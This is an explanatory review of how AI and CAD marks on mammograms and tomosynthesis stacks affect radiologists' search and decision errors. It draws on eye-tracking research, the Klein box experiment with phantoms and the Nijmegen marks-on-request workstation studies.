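# How AI marks on breast scans affect search errors and decision errors by radiologists

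## How a visible cancer is missed and what the software shows

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks places on a medical image that may show disease. In breast screening, radiologists, the doctors who read the scans, use it to reduce the number of visible cancers that go unreported. Current AI products are a form of CAD.

Radiologists sometimes miss a visible cancer because they never look at it. Other times they look directly at it but move on, or study it and mistake it for normal tissue. A box on the image can draw a radiologist's attention to an area they skipped, but it may do little if they have already looked there and judged it harmless. For that reason, some researchers prefer software that shows nothing until the radiologist asks about a particular spot. Boxes may also draw attention away from cancers the software failed to mark.

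### The screening task

A screening programme invites women without symptoms for mammography, an X-ray of the breast. The standard examination produces two images of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one at a slant from the side (the mediolateral oblique view). In the reading sessions of *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists*, the four new images appeared in one row, with any earlier mammograms in a row beneath for comparison. After viewing the images, the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy.

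Few women who attend breast screening have cancer. England's programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, put the North American figure at three or four per 1,000. Recalls are far more common. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, put them at about 10% of screening mammograms in the United States, so roughly 100 of every 1,000 women are recalled and three to five have cancer.

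Mammograms are difficult to read partly because they flatten the breast. Strands of tissue at different depths can cross in the picture and resemble the radiating pattern of a tumour. Digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT) reduces this problem by producing a stack of thin X-ray slices that the radiologist scrolls through. Automated breast ultrasound also produces a three-dimensional volume, but uses sound waves instead of X-rays.

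Some cancers leave no sign on the image that a reader could be expected to report. Studies of reading errors focus on cancers that Wolfe and colleagues call "retrospectively visible", meaning that a reviewer who knows where to look can find them on the earlier images.

### Following the eyes

Researchers use an eye tracker to find out whether a radiologist looked at such a cancer. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes one, a small device in front of the screen with two infrared lights and a camera between them. The lights produce a reflection on the surface of the eye. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) explains that most modern trackers compare the position of that reflection with the centre of the pupil to compute where on the screen the eye is aimed.

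The recording consists of pauses, called fixations, and rapid jumps between them, called saccades. People make three or four saccades a second. Dwell time is the total duration of all fixations on a region, so three fixations of 200 milliseconds (ms) on the same region give a dwell time of 600 ms. For DBT, the tracker needs a third coordinate, the number of the slice on the screen at each moment.

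An eye tracker records the point where a reader is looking, but the reader also takes in some of the area around it. The useful field of view is the area around a fixation within which a reader can be expected to notice a lesion. Its size varies. Vision is less sharp away from the centre of gaze, and surrounding detail makes an object harder to pick out, so a large bright mass is noticeable from further away than a faint one in dense tissue. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews experiments on chest X-rays that give some idea of the range. In one, readers found lung nodules most effectively within 3.5 degrees of visual angle from the point of fixation. In another, detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees away.

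Researchers therefore have to assume a size for the useful field. A common choice for flat images is a circle 5 degrees across, which at a viewing distance of 50 cm reaches a little over 2 cm on each side of the fixation. For chest CT, which also produces slices, *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* used 2.5 degrees because the useful field shrinks as images become more complex.

This assumption affects coverage, the share of the breast that falls inside the useful field of view of at least one fixation. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), computed coverage with a radius of 2.5 degrees. A radius of 3.5 degrees would have almost doubled the area of the circle around each fixation. Wu and Wolfe therefore advise treating any single coverage figure with caution and putting more trust in comparisons that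 use the same circle for both conditions. They add that full coverage is not the ideal, because experts learn to skip parts of an image where a target is unlikely to be.

### Three ways to miss the same lesion

In 1978, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody proposed using eye movements to sort missed lesions into three kinds. They studied lung nodules on chest X-rays, and researchers have since applied the scheme to mammograms.

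Three radiologists could miss the same small mass, a pale patch with slightly ragged edges in the upper outer part of the left breast, in different ways. The first makes a search error, scanning the middle of the breast and the area behind the nipple without fixating on or near the mass. The second makes a recognition error, looking at the mass for 250 ms and moving on with no sign of interest. The third makes a decision error. This radiologist looks at the mass, checks the other breast and returns to the mass twice, spending a second and a half on it in total, but concludes that it is overlapping normal tissue and does not recall the woman.

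All three women get the same result, and only eye tracking can distinguish the cases. Wolfe and colleagues, describing the 1978 study, put the line between recognition and decision errors at a dwell time of 480 ms. Brunyé and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same early work, report 600 ms. The classification also depends on how close to the lesion the eyes must land. In their own mammogram experiment, Wolfe and colleagues counted a lesion as fixated if the eyes landed inside a box drawn around it or within 1.5 degrees of its centre. A stricter distance would reclassify some recognition errors as search errors, even if the radiologist did nothing differently.

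The names describe mental events, but the tracker records only where the reader looks and for how long. A long dwell suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reader noticed something odd and considered it. There is evidence that people can look at something without registering it. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe recount, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a chest CT scan, and 20 of 24 radiologists searching for nodules failed to report it. Those who missed it fixated on it for an average of 329 ms. By the usual boundary, most of these misses were recognition errors.

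Researchers disagree about how often each kind of miss occurs in mammography and how far the classification can be trusted. Both questions bear on what the software is meant to achieve.

### Detection as a chain

The classification implies that a reader must get through three steps to report a visible cancer. In symbols:

P(report) = P(fixated) × P(recognised, given fixated) × P(judged suspicious, given recognised)

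A lesion counts as "fixated" here if it fell within whatever distance the researchers allow around a fixation. A search error is a failure at the first factor, a recognition error at the second, and a decision error at the third.

In an invented example, readers fixate 90% of visible cancers, recognise something in 90% of those, and judge 80% of the recognised ones suspicious. They report 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, of the cancers. Of every 100 cancers, they miss 10 through search errors, 9 through recognition errors and about 16 through decision errors. Marks that drew their eyes to every cancer would eliminate the search errors but raise reporting only to 72%, because readers would still fail to recognise or would dismiss some of the newly fixated cancers. Software that corrected every decision error and changed nothing else would raise reporting from 65% to 81%.

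Even the 72% may be too high, because it is based on the assumption that the rescued cancers are no harder than the rest. Wolfe and colleagues cite a study in which cancers that the original screeners had missed drew readers' attention more slowly than those they had caught. A lesion that doesn't attract the eye may well be hard to interpret too.

Researchers have measured this chain for lung scans. *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* (Rubin, Roos and colleagues, 2015) tracked 13 radiologists as they read 40 chest CT scans containing 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm wide. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that the radiologists' gaze took in between 86 and 143 of the nodules. The lowest success rate at recognising and accepting nodules within reach of the gaze was 47 out of 100, and the highest was 103 out of 124. In the formula,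 the reader with the lowest rate has a P(fixated) of 100/157, or 0.64, and a combined value of 0.47 for the two later factors, which gives 30% of all nodules reported. The reader with the highest rate reported 66%, and most of the difference between the two came from recognising and accepting nodules rather than from looking at them.

### What the software can show

CAD products differ in what they display and when. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) distinguishes software for a second reading from software for concurrent reading.

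In second reading, the radiologist first reads the images unaided and forms an opinion. The software then overlays marks (boxes, circles or outlines) on every area it scored as suspicious, and the radiologist checks each one. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the older technology, reports that the FDA required this order for mammography and told radiologists not to drop their own findings because the software had not marked them. These marks mainly affect P(fixated). They can also help with recognition, because the radiologist looks again at lesions that first got only a glance. They influence judgement less, because the radiologist knows that most marks are false. The same review mentions a study in which radiologists dismissed 97.4% of marks.

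With concurrent reading, the radiologist can see the marks from the start. The marks affect the same factors, but they can also steer the search before the radiologist has formed an independent opinion. P(fixated) may rise at marked places and fall elsewhere, which would make the radiologist less likely to look at an unmarked cancer.

Interactive CAD shows marks only on request, so the reader has to find a suspicious place first. Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, describe a system that hides each mark and its suspicion score unless the reader queries that location. In the workstation described in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, the radiologist clicks on a doubtful patch. If the software has scored that spot above a threshold, the score appears with an outline, coloured from yellow for a low estimate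 of malignancy to red for a high one. Otherwise nothing appears, and no command reveals all the marks at once. This display acts on the reader's judgement of a place they have already found, so it cannot raise P(fixated), and its designers accepted that it would not prevent oversights.

The threshold matters in every design. In that workstation, the researchers set it to allow an average of two false marks per image on normal cases, or about eight on a full four-image examination. Across their 120 test cases, the software could display 587 regions, 41 of which were on a cancer. It failed to mark 7 of the 40 cancers. A lower threshold would probably catch some of those seven but produce more false marks.

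A score for the whole examination does not show where a cancer might be. It can still affect how long the radiologist keeps looking and how readily she recalls the woman for more tests, so it may slightly change any of the three factors.

Current products combine these elements. The system that Gommers and colleagues tested scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and assigns the examination to a risk category. In the examples RSNA published, the categories range from low risk (highest region score under 40) to very high risk (80 or more). During the reading, the radiologist turns on markers that show calcifications (small deposits of calcium) as diamonds and soft-tissue lesions as circles. In three-dimensional imaging, a display can also help the radiologist navigate. The ultrasound workstation in *Evaluation of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) in Screening Automated Breast Ultrasound*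 condenses the three-dimensional scan into one overview image with dark spots at suspicious places, and clicking a spot takes the reader to that position in the scan.

### Measuring whether readers do better

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist does not recall. A radiologist can always raise sensitivity by recalling more women, but this lowers specificity, so neither number is very informative by itself.

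To get round this, researchers ask readers for a score as well as a yes or no, for example from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly cancer). They work out what sensitivity and specificity would have been at every possible cut-off. Plotting sensitivity against the share of normal examinations recalled gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen examination with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. It can therefore improve while recalls stay the same, if the scores on either side of the cut-off separate cancers from normal examinations better. The FDA recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside the AUC.

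Ordinary ROC analysis gives a radiologist full credit for recalling a woman with cancer, even if the radiologist overlooked the cancer and recalled her because of a harmless patch elsewhere. This is a problem for research on marks. Location-based analysis (LROC) counts a cancer as found only if the reader pointed to the right place. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* defined this as within 2 cm of the cancer in at least one view. It also analysed only the part of the curve where readers recall fewer than 10% of normal cases, since screening radiologists usually work in that range.

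These figures usually come from reader studies, in which several radiologists interpret the same cases with and without the software. Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 examinations under both conditions. When the two readings take place in separate sessions, the FDA advises randomising the order of cases and conditions, and leaving at least four weeks between sessions so that readers do not recognise the cases. For second-reading software, both readings can take place in one session, with the radiologist's answer recorded before and after the marks appear.

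Half of those 150 examinations contained cancer. At England's rate of 9 per 1,000, researchers would have needed more than 8,000 ordinary screening examinations to collect the same 75 cancers. At half a minute each, every radiologist would have spent nearly 70 hours reading them without the software and the same time reading them with it. A set of 150 ordinary screening examinations would contain only one or two cancers, far too few to measure sensitivity. Researchers sometimes choose difficult cancers as well. In the marks-on-request study, the original screeners had missed all 40 cancers. Choosing such cancers makes an effect easier to detect but pushes sensitivity well below what the same readers would achieve in a clinic.

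Readers miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms when cancer is common. Brunyé and colleagues report that in laboratory searches by ordinary volunteers, detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing a target dropped from 50% to 1%. Radiologists also missed more cancers when researchers slipped test cases into their normal workload than when the same cases appeared in a laboratory set with 50% prevalence. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, three quarters of the mammograms contained a cancer, and the readers reported a lesion on about half of the normal ones.

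## The case that boxes on the image stop lesions going unseen

A radiologist who makes a search error doesn't know where to look. A box on the image shows her where, even if she thinks she has finished searching and doesn't suspect that part of the breast. Klein, Karmakar and colleagues (2024), in *Greater benefits of deep learning-based computer-aided detection systems for finding small signals*, tested boxes rather than marks that appear only on request, because people don't click on a lesion they have never looked at.

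How much boxes help depends on how many lesions the reader would otherwise never look at directly, and on how easily she recognises them once she does. The case for boxes is therefore strongest for lesions that are hard to notice in peripheral vision but obvious when viewed directly, in images too large to search fully. In DBT, the best example is a microcalcification, a calcium speck that can be an early sign of cancer but may appear on only a few slices.

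### Why people miss small lesions in a stack

A DBT scan has 50 to 90 slices, and radiologists spend two to three minutes on it on average, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Search Errors in 3D Volumetric Images* (Klein, 2024). At 250 to 350 ms per fixation, they can make at most about 14 fixations per slice, and only if they spend three minutes on 50 slices and keep their fixations short. A two-minute reading of 90 slices with long fixations leaves time for fewer than four per slice.

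Radiologists therefore rely heavily on peripheral vision as they scroll. This works reasonably well for masses, which are often noticeable some distance from where the radiologist is looking and stay in view for many slices. But microcalcifications are easy to see only near the point of gaze, and the radiologist scrolls past them in a few turns of the wheel.

In *Under-exploration of Three-Dimensional Images Leads to Search Errors for Small Salient Targets*, Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2021) compared how well people and algorithms found targets in single images and in three-dimensional stacks of images. The images showed either filtered noise or digital breast phantoms, which are computer-generated breasts with simulated lesions. The researchers ran an "ideal observer", a calculation that makes the best possible use of the image data, on the noise and a neural network on the phantoms.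 Both did better with stacks, which contain more information about the target. People did worse with stacks when the target was small, missing many targets that they found easily in a single image. They had no such problem with larger targets. Klein reports that in a large fraction of the small-target misses, the person had never looked directly at the target. Twelve radiologists who searched realistic phantoms also had high miss rates for small targets.

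When Lago and colleagues told people to search for longer, they missed 75% fewer small targets, with no increase in false positives. This suggests that most of the missed targets were easy to identify but people had not reached them. Extra time does not always help, though. In *Visual Perception*, a commentary on the study, Wolfe (2021) recalls an experiment in which he and his colleagues made people spend longer looking for threats in luggage X-rays, without improving their performance. He suggests that the results may differ because people overlooked small details in the first study but misinterpreted ambiguous objects in the luggage X-rays.

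People also stop too early because they think they have seen more than they have. *Three-Dimensional Disadvantage*, UC Santa Barbara's account of the same research, reports that people searched about half of the area in the stacks but estimated that they had searched more than 80%. Klein studied why with six trained observers, who first estimated how well they could see each target when not looking directly at it. They stopped searching the stacks after covering about as much of the flat image plane, ignoring depth, as they did in a single image. They seem to have treated a place as checked once they had looked there on any slice, although a small target could lie at the same place 30 slices further down.

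*Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* helps to test the peripheral-vision explanation because it used much smaller images than Lago and colleagues did. Their images could span up to 30 degrees of visual angle, so much of the image was far from the point of gaze at any moment. If peripheral vision is the cause, the problem should shrink with the display. With the smaller images, people located small targets more efficiently in stacks than in single images, the reverse of what Lago and colleagues found.

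The second finding comes from lung scans. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* (Ba et al., 2020) notes that the radiologists in Rubin's nodule study covered only 26% of the lung but fixated about 75% of the nodules. If their eyes had moved at random, they would have fixated about a quarter, so peripheral vision must have led them to many of the nodules they fixated. Low coverage is therefore a poor guide to how many lesions a reader will miss, unless the lesions are also hard to see in the periphery.

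Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation*, conclude from earlier comparisons that image stacks such as DBT generally improve accuracy, helping readers find more lesions and raise fewer false alarms. However, readers search for longer, cover less of the image and, in at least one comparison, detect microcalcifications less well.

Radiologists could in principle avoid overlooking lesions by searching more thoroughly. Eckstein, Lago and Abbey (2018), in *Evaluation of search strategies for microcalcifications and masses in 3D images*, had some readers "drill", keeping their eyes on a few regions while scrolling quickly, and others "scan", moving their eyes across each slice. Readers who scanned were better at detecting simulated microcalcifications but took five times as long. For masses, the strategy made little difference. Few screening programmes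 could spend five times as long on each reading, and boxes might achieve a similar improvement while saving time.

### An experiment with boxes

Klein and colleagues tested this with 16 undergraduates, who first practised with feedback. They searched breast phantoms of 64 slices for one of two targets. The small target was a sphere 0.3 mm across, similar to a microcalcification, that spanned about 6 slices. The large target was a mass about 7 mm across that spanned about 15 slices and had edges that faded into the surrounding tissue. Half of the trials contained a target, and participants knew which kind to look for. They searched with no time limit, clicked on the target if they found one, then rated their confidence from 1 (surely absent) to 8 (surely present).

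Each participant searched both full stacks and single slices, with and without boxes, leaving at least two weeks between the two conditions. On single-slice trials with a target, the slice passed through the target's centre.

A neural network supplied the boxes. The researchers adjusted its settings so that it boxed 31 of the 40 targets in every condition, but the number of false boxes varied. Stacks averaged four or five boxes when the target was small and about eight when it was large, while single slices averaged about one. By a rough calculation from these averages, about 9% of boxes were on a target in the small-target stacks, 5% in the large-target stacks, and between 30% and 40% on single slices.

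The table gives the results Klein and colleagues reported. In each pair, the result without boxes comes first. Search errors and misses after fixation are percentages of all targets.

| Task | Change in AUC | Search errors | Misses after fixation | Coverage | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small target, stack | +0.098 | 19.7% → 7.0% | 8.9% → 3.8% | 14.0% → 9.0% | 43.0 s → 27.8 s |
| Small target, single slice | +0.029 | 5.6% → 1.7% | 14.7% → 14.2% | 57.6% → 43.8% | 14.1 s → 10.6 s |
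| Large target, stack | +0.048 | 7.1% → 3.6% | 18.5% → 17.0% | 10.8% → 8.7% | 32.4 s → 28.5 s |
| Large target, single slice | +0.076 | 2.8% → 0.9% | 19.4% → 16.0% | 45.0% → 41.0% | 10.9 s → 10.8 s |

Boxes helped most when participants searched a stack for the small target. Participants reported 89% of these targets with boxes and 71% without, while false alarms stayed about the same (13% and 15%). On single slices, the improvement in AUC for the small target could have been due to chance. The researchers estimated that boxes improved AUC by 0.066 more in stacks than on single slices, using a resampling method that gives slightly different values from those in the table. This difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.035).

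The boxes helped more in the stacks even though a far smaller share of them were correct there. A correct box can save a search through 64 slices, and checking a false one takes only a glance. Without boxes, participants spent 14 seconds on a single slice and covered 58% of it, compared with 43 seconds and 14% for a stack. Searching even every sixth slice of a stack as thoroughly as a single slice would have taken about two and a half minutes.

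The network was also better at detecting the small target in stacks than on single slices, while people were worse. Without a human reader, it distinguished stacks with the target from stacks without it perfectly (an AUC of 1.0), compared with an AUC of 0.931 on single slices. People reported 80% of small targets on single slices and 71% in stacks. A neural network analyses every part of every slice at full resolution, so it has no equivalent of peripheral vision. But this network had trained on phantoms of the same kind, and a network reading real scans would not be perfect.

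For the large target, the AUC rose by 0.076 on single slices and by 0.048 in stacks, but the rise in stacks was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The two gains did not differ significantly, although the researchers had predicted that boxes would help more on single slices, where surrounding tissue hides a mass more effectively.

### Whether the boxes prevented search errors

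Klein and colleagues also asked who benefited most. They first measured each participant's useful field of view for each target, because a person with good peripheral vision can cover more of an image with the same number of fixations. Participants stared at a cross while a slice appeared for 200 ms, and judged whether there was a target at a marked spot 5 degrees away. The average AUC was 0.711 for the small target and 0.863 for the large one. The researchers then assumed perfect detection at the point of gaze and fitted a curve of the form

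AUC(E) = exp(−E² / 2s²)

where E is the distance from the point of gaze in degrees and s determines how quickly detection declines. They put the edge of the useful field where the AUC falls to 0.82. For the group averages, this works out at about 3.8 degrees for the small target and 5.8 degrees for the large one, so each fixation covered more than twice as much area when the target was large. Two points are too few to test the shape of such a curve, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a straight line and several other cut-offs.

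In the small-target stacks, participants who had covered the least without boxes tended to gain the most from them (r = −0.528, p = 0.036). Alternative calculations gave correlations between −0.42 and −0.53. There was no significant relationship for the large target.

This correlation is weak evidence that boxes prevent search errors. People who explore little may also be less motivated or less skilled, which would give them more room to improve with any kind of help. The sample was also small. When the researchers left out one unusual participant, a similar correlation for small targets on single slices shrank from −0.692 to −0.373 and was no longer significant.

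Better evidence comes from where participants looked on the trials they got wrong. Klein and colleagues counted a miss as a search error if no fixation came within 2.5 degrees of the target and, in stacks, within a few slices of its centre. They called all other misses recognition errors, however long the participant looked at the target, so this category also includes decision errors. The table labels these as misses after fixation.

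Without boxes, about 70% of the small-target misses in stacks were search errors. For the large target, the figure was under 30%, and participants had looked at most of the masses they missed. Boxes cut search errors for the small target by almost two thirds, the only significant change in either kind of miss after correction for multiple tests.

The chain formula can be used to estimate how much looking in the right place contributed. If participants fixated every target that they reported, P(fixated) for the small target in stacks rose from 0.80 to 0.93, and the chance of reporting a fixated target rose from 0.89 to 0.96. The first change alone would have raised the share of targets reported from 71% to about 83%. It therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 18-point improvement, and a better response to targets already in view accounts for the rest. Misses after fixation fell, though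 they would have risen if the newly fixated targets had been hard to recognise. They probably fell because a bright sphere is easy to identify once someone looks straight at it.

Klein and colleagues counted any rating of 5 or more on a target trial as a hit, without requiring a click in the right place. Some participants may therefore have overlooked the target and answered "present" because of something else. This weakness in the classification matters more for the large target, where participants also reported a target on about 30% of the trials that had none.

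For the large target, search errors on single slices fell by only 2 percentage points, which is unlikely to explain much of the improvement in AUC. Klein and colleagues suggest that a box may have made participants more confident when it marked a place they already suspected. In that case, the box would have confirmed a mass they had already found.

Kavuri, Gifford and Das (2026), in *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks*, also found few search errors on single DBT slices. They tracked the gaze of six physicists and engineers looking for lesions of 3 and 6 mm. Search errors accounted for only 4% of the lesions. The observers fixated another 15% without correctly locating them, and 25% were not visible enough to find. A box that drew attention to a new place could have corrected few of these failures.

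In the 2021 commentary, Wolfe expected better imaging and AI to reduce decision errors by making ambiguous lesions clearer, but thought search and recognition errors would be much harder to fix, partly because people are bad at keeping track of where they have looked. The small-target results are evidence against this view of search errors. A box doesn't require the reader to remember where she has looked, and it can mark a lesion in an area she was sure she had checked.

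### From phantoms to patients

The participants were students, so the size of the benefit may differ for radiologists. Klein and colleagues still expect radiologists to benefit, because everyone's peripheral vision is limited and Lago and colleagues found that radiologists also miss small targets in stacks. This is good evidence that radiologists make search errors, but weaker evidence that they would respond to boxes as the students did. Radiologists may have learned from long experience of false marks to dismiss most of the software's suggestions, whereas half of the trials in the experiment contained a target and the students had good reason to check every box.

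The same laboratory has since studied radiologists on this kind of phantom. VIU Lab's *New paper by Aditya shows why CNN model observers can be better* (2025) describes research comparing radiologists' accuracy and eye movements with those of several computer models. The neural network predicted radiologists' searches better than older models did, but it did not reproduce the human difficulty with small targets in stacks. The research aimed to find better substitutes for human readers and did not test whether boxes help those readers.

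The task was also simpler than screening. Participants saw a picture of the target before each search, while a radiologist has to look for masses, calcifications and distorted tissue at the same time. There was never more than one target, but real microcalcifications often appear in clusters. These may be easier to notice than a single speck, although Klein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that clusters are also hard to see in the periphery.

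In all four conditions, participants covered less of the image when they had boxes. This saved time on the small target, but it could be dangerous when the software fails to mark a lesion. The error rates in the table combine boxed and unboxed targets, so they don't show whether the boxes led to more errors on the nine unboxed targets in each condition.

Perhaps the most important difference is that radiologists searching a DBT stack usually also have a flat image, either an ordinary mammogram or a synthetic one that software computes from the DBT data. In another experiment in her dissertation, Klein found that a synthetic image guided people's eyes to suspicious regions of the stack and let them find small targets they would otherwise have missed. A radiologist who notices a bright speck on the flat image already knows roughly where to look in the stack. Klein and colleagues accept that,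 when such an image is available, boxes might do little more than shorten reading time.

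## The case that software should support judgement when the reader asks

A box around a mass is less useful to a radiologist who has already examined the mass and judged it harmless. From 2003 onwards, a research group in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, argued that most missed masses had been seen but misjudged, so software that only guards against oversights addresses a minority of misses. The group wanted software to help radiologists judge the places they were already unsure about and to hide its other marks.

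Part of the evidence came from older CAD systems. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* cites several studies in which radiologists missed important lesions that the software had marked. If they had simply overlooked those lesions, the marks should have corrected many of the misses.

AuntMinnie's *CAD mass markers aid in reduction of mammographic interpretation errors* (2003) covers work in which Nico Karssemeijer and colleagues proposed defining errors by what radiologists report, without tracking their eyes. A radiologist makes a search error if she does not report a visible lesion, and an interpretation error if she reports it but does not consider it worth acting on. This definition can undercount errors of judgement, because a radiologist who studies a mass for a second and a half, decides it is normal tissue and reports nothing is counted as making a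 search error. It can also overcount them, because readers in an experiment may report faint findings that they would pass over in a clinic.

The group's other complaint about prompts was false marks. Samulski and colleagues put the usual rate for mass-detection software in clinics at about 0.5 false marks per image. At that rate, 1,000 four-image examinations would contain about 2,000 false marks. If nine of the women had cancer and the software marked every cancer in both views, there would be 18 correct marks, so a radiologist who dismissed every mark would be right 99% of the time. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) found that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of prompts, although the software still reduced their errors. This doesn't show that they had stopped trusting the software, because most marks are false and should be dismissed.

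Software that produces many false marks can still be a good adviser, because radiologists would never consider many of the places it marks. When the Nijmegen group looked only at places that radiologists had picked out themselves, the software performed about as well as experienced readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD could work as second reader, Dutch researchers say* (2012) describes another test, in which a program that the group had developed performed about as well as residents (doctors still training as specialists).

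### Averaging two scores

The group first tested the idea without showing radiologists any marks. In the 2003 study, ten radiologists read 500 examinations, half of them normal, and scored their findings. The researchers then combined each radiologist's scores with the software's. This raised average sensitivity by 7.0 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points when they combined two radiologists' readings.

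The method is a weighted average:

combined score = (1 − w) × reader's score + w × software's score

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. In the version Samulski and colleagues used, only places the reader reported get a combined score. If the software marked the place in both views of the breast, the higher of its two scores counts. If it did not mark the place at all, the software's score is zero.

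In an invented example, w is 0.4, both scores run from 0 (harmless) to 100 (certainly cancer), and a combined score of 50 or more leads to a recall. A radiologist gives a faint cancer a score of 40, and the software gives it 90. The combined score is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60, so the woman is recalled, although the radiologist alone would have dismissed the cancer. In another woman, the radiologist gives overlapping normal tissue a score of 55, and the software gives it 10. The combined score is 37, which prevents a false alarm.

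The formula can also do harm. Suppose the radiologist gives a third woman's cancer a score of 70, but the software does not mark it. The combined score drops to 42, and the woman goes home without further tests. If a fourth woman has a cancer that the radiologist never reported, the formula makes no difference, even if the software gave the cancer a score of 95.

*Validation of radiologists' findings by computer-aided detection (CAD) software* (Van Zelst, Tan and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment in Nijmegen that used eight radiologists' unaided readings of 120 breast ultrasound examinations, 30 of which contained cancer. The researchers discarded every finding that had no software mark within 10 mm. This removed 43% of the findings that the radiologists had considered worth at least a follow-up, and about 85% of the discarded findings were harmless. Over the range of false-positive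 rates that matters in screening, the area under the curve rose from 0.126 to 0.142 out of a possible 0.2 (p = 0.037).

But the veto also rejected eight cancers that radiologists had found. The software had missed four of them. It had marked the other four, but the matching rule failed to connect its marks with the radiologists'. In two of these, both large tumours, the marks were more than 10 mm apart.

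Samulski and colleagues doubted that clinics would accept a formula that changed radiologists' scores after they had finished reading. They built a workstation that let radiologists decide for themselves how much weight to give the software's output.

### What happens after a click

Before a session starts, the software analyses the images on a separate server. The workstation receives the regions that scored above the threshold but doesn't display them, so the radiologist begins with unmarked images.

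When the radiologist clicks on a mass that the software has marked, a coloured outline and the software's score appear. She decides how much weight to give that score. To report the mass, she marks it and gives it her own score from 0 to 100, and she can do this whatever score the software gave it.

The two scores could run in opposite directions. In an example the researchers published, a red outline and a software score close to zero indicated that a mass was very probably cancer.

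If nothing appears when the radiologist asks about a spot, she can't tell whether the software found nothing there or found something that scored just below the threshold. She may still be reassured, which would be a mistake for the 7 of 40 test cancers that the software failed to mark.

### Nine readers and 40 missed cancers

Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues (2008), in *An interactive computer aided decision support system for detection of masses*, tested the workstation with two radiologists and four non-radiologists. The six read 60 examinations, including 20 with subtle cancers that screening had missed, and performed significantly better with the workstation than without it.

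Samulski and colleagues reported a larger test in 2010, with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms. The 120 examinations included 40 with a cancerous mass that the original screeners had missed. The researchers left out cases with only microcalcifications. They told the readers about this exclusion and roughly what share of the cases were abnormal. Everyone read each examination twice, once with marks available and once without. In each session, marks were available for half of the cases, so neither condition always came first.

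The table shows the average share of cancers that readers located correctly, across the cut-offs at which they would recall fewer than 10% of normal cases. The last column shows what the result would have been with the weighted average.

| Readers | Without software | Marks on request | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
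| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

Eight of the nine readers improved, while the ninth, a radiologist, fell from 30.2% to 25.7%. The overall gain of 9.7 points was statistically significant (p = 0.012). Most of it came from the non-radiologists, who gained 14 points, compared with 4.4 for the radiologists.

The p-value comes from a test on the nine readers' individual changes. The same test on the four radiologists alone gives p = 0.375. With only four readers, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.125 even if all of them had improved. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that showing marks on request helps the people who would use them in a screening programme.

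The two groups performed equally well without the software, so a lower starting level does not explain why the non-radiologists gained more. Training may explain part of the difference, since the non-radiologists practised on 60 examinations and the radiologists on 10 to 30. The weighted average fits this explanation because it added just under 8 points for both groups. The software's scores were apparently as informative for the radiologists as for the non-radiologists, but the radiologists got only a little over half of the available benefit when they weighed the scores themselves. The radiologist who got worse with marks on request would have reached 37.0% with the weighted average.

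Readers also saw about twice as many false marks as ordinary prompts would have shown, even though marks appeared only where they asked. Samulski and colleagues had allowed two false marks per image, four times the usual rate for prompts, because they expected readers to leave many of them hidden. Readers left half of them hidden, but the average reader still uncovered about 272. Most of the examinations had only one view of each breast, so there were about 290 images in total, or a little over 0.9 uncovered false marks per image. Readers may have tolerated these marks better because they had chosen to ask about each place where one appeared.

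### Whether clicking was also a way of searching

Samulski and colleagues attributed the whole gain to better interpretation, because the workstation did not display prompts. But the chance to see marks might encourage readers to explore more of the image. A reader who clicks on every slightly pale patch may uncover an outline somewhere they would otherwise have only glanced at. Without eye tracking, the researchers couldn't tell how often this happened.

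By clicking, readers uncovered an average of 305 of the 587 available regions, but one non-radiologist uncovered 500 and one radiologist 444. AuntMinnieEurope's *Interactive use of mammo CAD may improve mass detection* (2008) describes what appear to be interim results from the same experiment, in which readers clicked on an average of 13.6 places per examination. The radiologists in the 2003 study reported an average of 0.77 findings per examination. Readers therefore probably did not seriously suspect most of the places they clicked.

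Samulski and colleagues argue that oversights were rare and that readers overlooked at most 12.2% of the cancers. They base this on the 41 places that the software marked correctly, five of which the average reader neither clicked on nor reported. However, this calculation leaves out the seven cancers without a mark, which readers may have overlooked more often. A click also doesn't show that the reader had noticed anything suspicious, since a reader who clicks almost everywhere will click on most of the cancers by chance.

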